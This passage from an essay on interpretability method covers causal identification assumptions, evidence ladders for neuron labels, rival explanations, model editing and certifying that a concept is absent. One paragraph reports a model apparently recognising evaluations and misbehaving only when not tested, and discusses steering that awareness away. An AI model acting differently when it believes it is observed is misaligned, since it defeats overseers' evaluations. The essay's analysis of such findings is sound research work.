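If a paper claimed that OpenAI's period neuron prepares the network for a capital letter, its abstract would have to say that the claim is causal and that the evidence comes from setting the neuron to zero after periods. Two assumptions are that zeroing the neuron doesn't activate a pathway the network normally leaves unused, and that no other neuron takes over its job. If another neuron does, capital letters will remain just as likely, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the period neuron has nothing to do with them.

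Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four did not state them at all. One of those four was the study of neuron explanations by Huang and colleagues. Lin and Liu say it assumed that single neurons were the right causal units. This criticism seems a little unfair, since Huang and colleagues also swapped groups of neurons.

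Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the omission is. They also report that none of a larger set of 30 papers had such a section, but the coders of that set worked from titles, abstracts and basic details, and could easily have missed a section in the body of a paper. The two coders also agreed only 57% of the time about how far the authors had disclosed their assumptions.

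The proposal doesn't depend on those counts. A list of assumptions can't separate two labels, but readers can use it to decide where to look for a rival that the experiment would have missed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the section could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for that.

#### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, start from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung concerns associations, such as whether a unit is active when a text mentions a year. The middle rung concerns interventions, such as whether changing the unit's activation changes the output. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, such as whether the output on a particular text would have been different if the unit had been inactive. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

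They rank machine-written explanations lowest because a high score supports only a claim about when the neuron activates, although people often read it as support for a claim about what the neuron represents.

The table applies both proposals to the label "2000 to 2003".

| Claim | Evidence that matches it | An assumption to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron activates on those years | accurate predictions on new texts | the texts are a fair sample |
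| Those years make it activate | edits that change only the year | nothing else relevant changed with the year |
| It makes the network act on the year | swaps of its activation between texts | the swap did not open an unused pathway |
| It stands for those years | some or all of the above | a theory of content |

The ladder fits the content claim badly. Joshi and colleagues mostly treat claims that use words like "represents" as counterfactual, and say that such claims need a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. Much of that model is available for a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same text with one activation altered and everything else computed as usual. But the results would still not show whether "rabbits" or "rabbits' shadows" is the better explanation, because no rung provides a theory of content.

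Joshi and colleagues also applied the ladder to 186 claims from 50 papers. They found that 53.5% used language that could suggest more than the method supported, or 47% when they excused common turns of phrase. A language model did most of the labelling, and humans checked some of it. When seven models repeated the task under the same instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, so the boundaries are clearly hard to draw. The labelling guide put "encodes" on the top rung, but the paper's checklist for researchers puts it on the bottom one. The study is better evidence that the field's vocabulary is unsettled than that any particular share of its claims is exaggerated.

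Their checklist is useful anyway. Researchers who follow it say what they measured, compare the method's rung with the claim's, name the alternatives they have not ruled out, and state where the result applies. If the method is too weak for the claim, they can run a stronger experiment or use a weaker verb, which for most published neuron labels would be "activates on".

### Do leftover rivals matter?

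Suppose a researcher has done all this and two explanations remain. Whether she should worry depends partly on what she thinks explanations are for.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead measure progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests where success should indicate progress toward a larger goal. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt it had learned little from measuring how well they reconstructed activations. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found the prediction mostly false.

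Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the real goal. In their view, the classifiers failed because the training data did not determine which features would carry over to new data. If so, the pragmatist still has to rule out rival explanations, at least those that make different predictions about the cases she cares about.

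Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm and that an explanation should describe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of its own learned structures, and they argue that this account is unique. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the network's. This excludes an algorithm that gives the right answers by the wrong steps, but not a rival explanation that implies the same activations at every layer, so "rabbits" and "rabbits' shadows" count as equally faithful. A realist who wants one description as well as one algorithm therefore needs more than faithfulness.

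*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes a position in between, accepting that a network may truly implement an algorithm that explains little. A good explanation should also be compact and help people predict what the system will do in new circumstances, so on this view one of two rival explanations could be better even if both are true.

#### The comparison with mechanics

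Méloux and colleagues compare the leftover choice to one in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different quantities but predict the same experimental results. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian approach gives one equation for the position x:

m · d²x/dt² = −kx

The Hamiltonian approach treats the momentum p as a separate quantity and gives two:

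dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx

Substituting m · dx/dt for p turns the pair of equations into the single equation, so anyone can translate between the two. This makes it doubtful that they conflict, and makes them similar to Davidson's two temperature scales.

Some of the remaining rivals are translations of each other in this way, including two labels with the same extension when both are read as activation claims. Most readings of the XOR network are not. If one reading says that a neuron means "at least one input is 1" and another says that it means "both are", they disagree about the neuron whenever exactly one input is 1, so neither is a translation of the other. The comparison with mechanics is a reason to check whether two rivals are translations of each other before arguing about them, but not to assume that they are.

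Some rival explanations may also remain only because nobody has tried the right test. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal any difference, but a magnet will.

#### Editing a model

Suppose an engineer wants to stop a model from inserting dates from 2000 to 2003 into its answers by holding the year neuron at zero. If the neuron also contributes to answers about presidents, the edit will damage those too, which she can check by asking the edited model about presidents. Beyond these effects, it makes no difference to her whether the neuron stands for the years or the presidential terms, so pragmatism works well here.

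It works only if she tests widely enough. According to Joshi and colleagues, edits to models often stop working when someone rephrases the question, and several edits may not combine as expected. They also think that editing a model's knowledge requires identifying the individual directions, while steering it may require only the right group of them.

The realist has to run the same tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers may not be able to control a behaviour reliably even after an experiment has confirmed a mechanism's causal role in it, and that an intervention may not transfer to another model. Knowing the right algorithm would help the engineer choose an edit, but she would still have to check that the edit worked. If two explanations are translations of each other, she can use whichever is more convenient.

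Rival explanations that haven't been ruled out matter more when an edit is also used to measure something. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model could tell when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The edit was useful because it showed that the 0% was not reliable evidence of good behaviour outside tests. But reading 8% as the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use assumes that the direction carried awareness of tests and little else. If it also carried general caution, removing it could have caused some of the misbehaviour.

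#### Certifying that a concept is absent

It is much harder to certify that a model lacks a dangerous concept, such as how to make nerve agents. Suppose an inspector searches the labels of a million units and finds no mention of nerve agents. The model may lack the concept, or it may have it in a form the labels miss. For instance, nerve agents are chemically related to some pesticides, so a unit that contributes to answers about both could have the label "pesticides" and a good score.

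The concept could also be spread over many units, with the label fitting none of them. Lin and Liu warn that if removing a unit has no effect, the network may still hold the information in a distributed form. The autoencoder may also have no unit for the concept. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

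A failed search is stronger evidence that a concept is absent if the search usually finds such concepts when they are present. If it finds them 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a failure multiplies the odds of absence by 1/0.2 = 5. The inspector could estimate the detection rate by training the concept into copies of the model and seeing how often the search finds it. Repeating the search adds little if it would fail for the same reason each time. For example, if the search can never detect a concept spread over many units, repeated failures do not change the odds that the concept is absent rather than spread out.

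A pragmatist who is satisfied when an explanation predicts the tested behaviour cannot choose between the two explanations, because both predict it. The realist is right to seek a full account of what the network computes, but nobody has one for a large model. The certificate is safe only if the concept is absent on every remaining explanation, including those that are awkward to state.

There may also be no definite fact about whether a unit stands for nerve agents or for a wider class of chemicals. The inspector can avoid that problem by certifying the model's behavior instead, for example that it gives no useful help with making nerve agents under a stated range of prompts, further training and changes to its activations. That claim is true or false even if there is no fact about what the unit stands for. But it covers more attempts than anyone can make, so the inspector would have to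 say which ones she tried.
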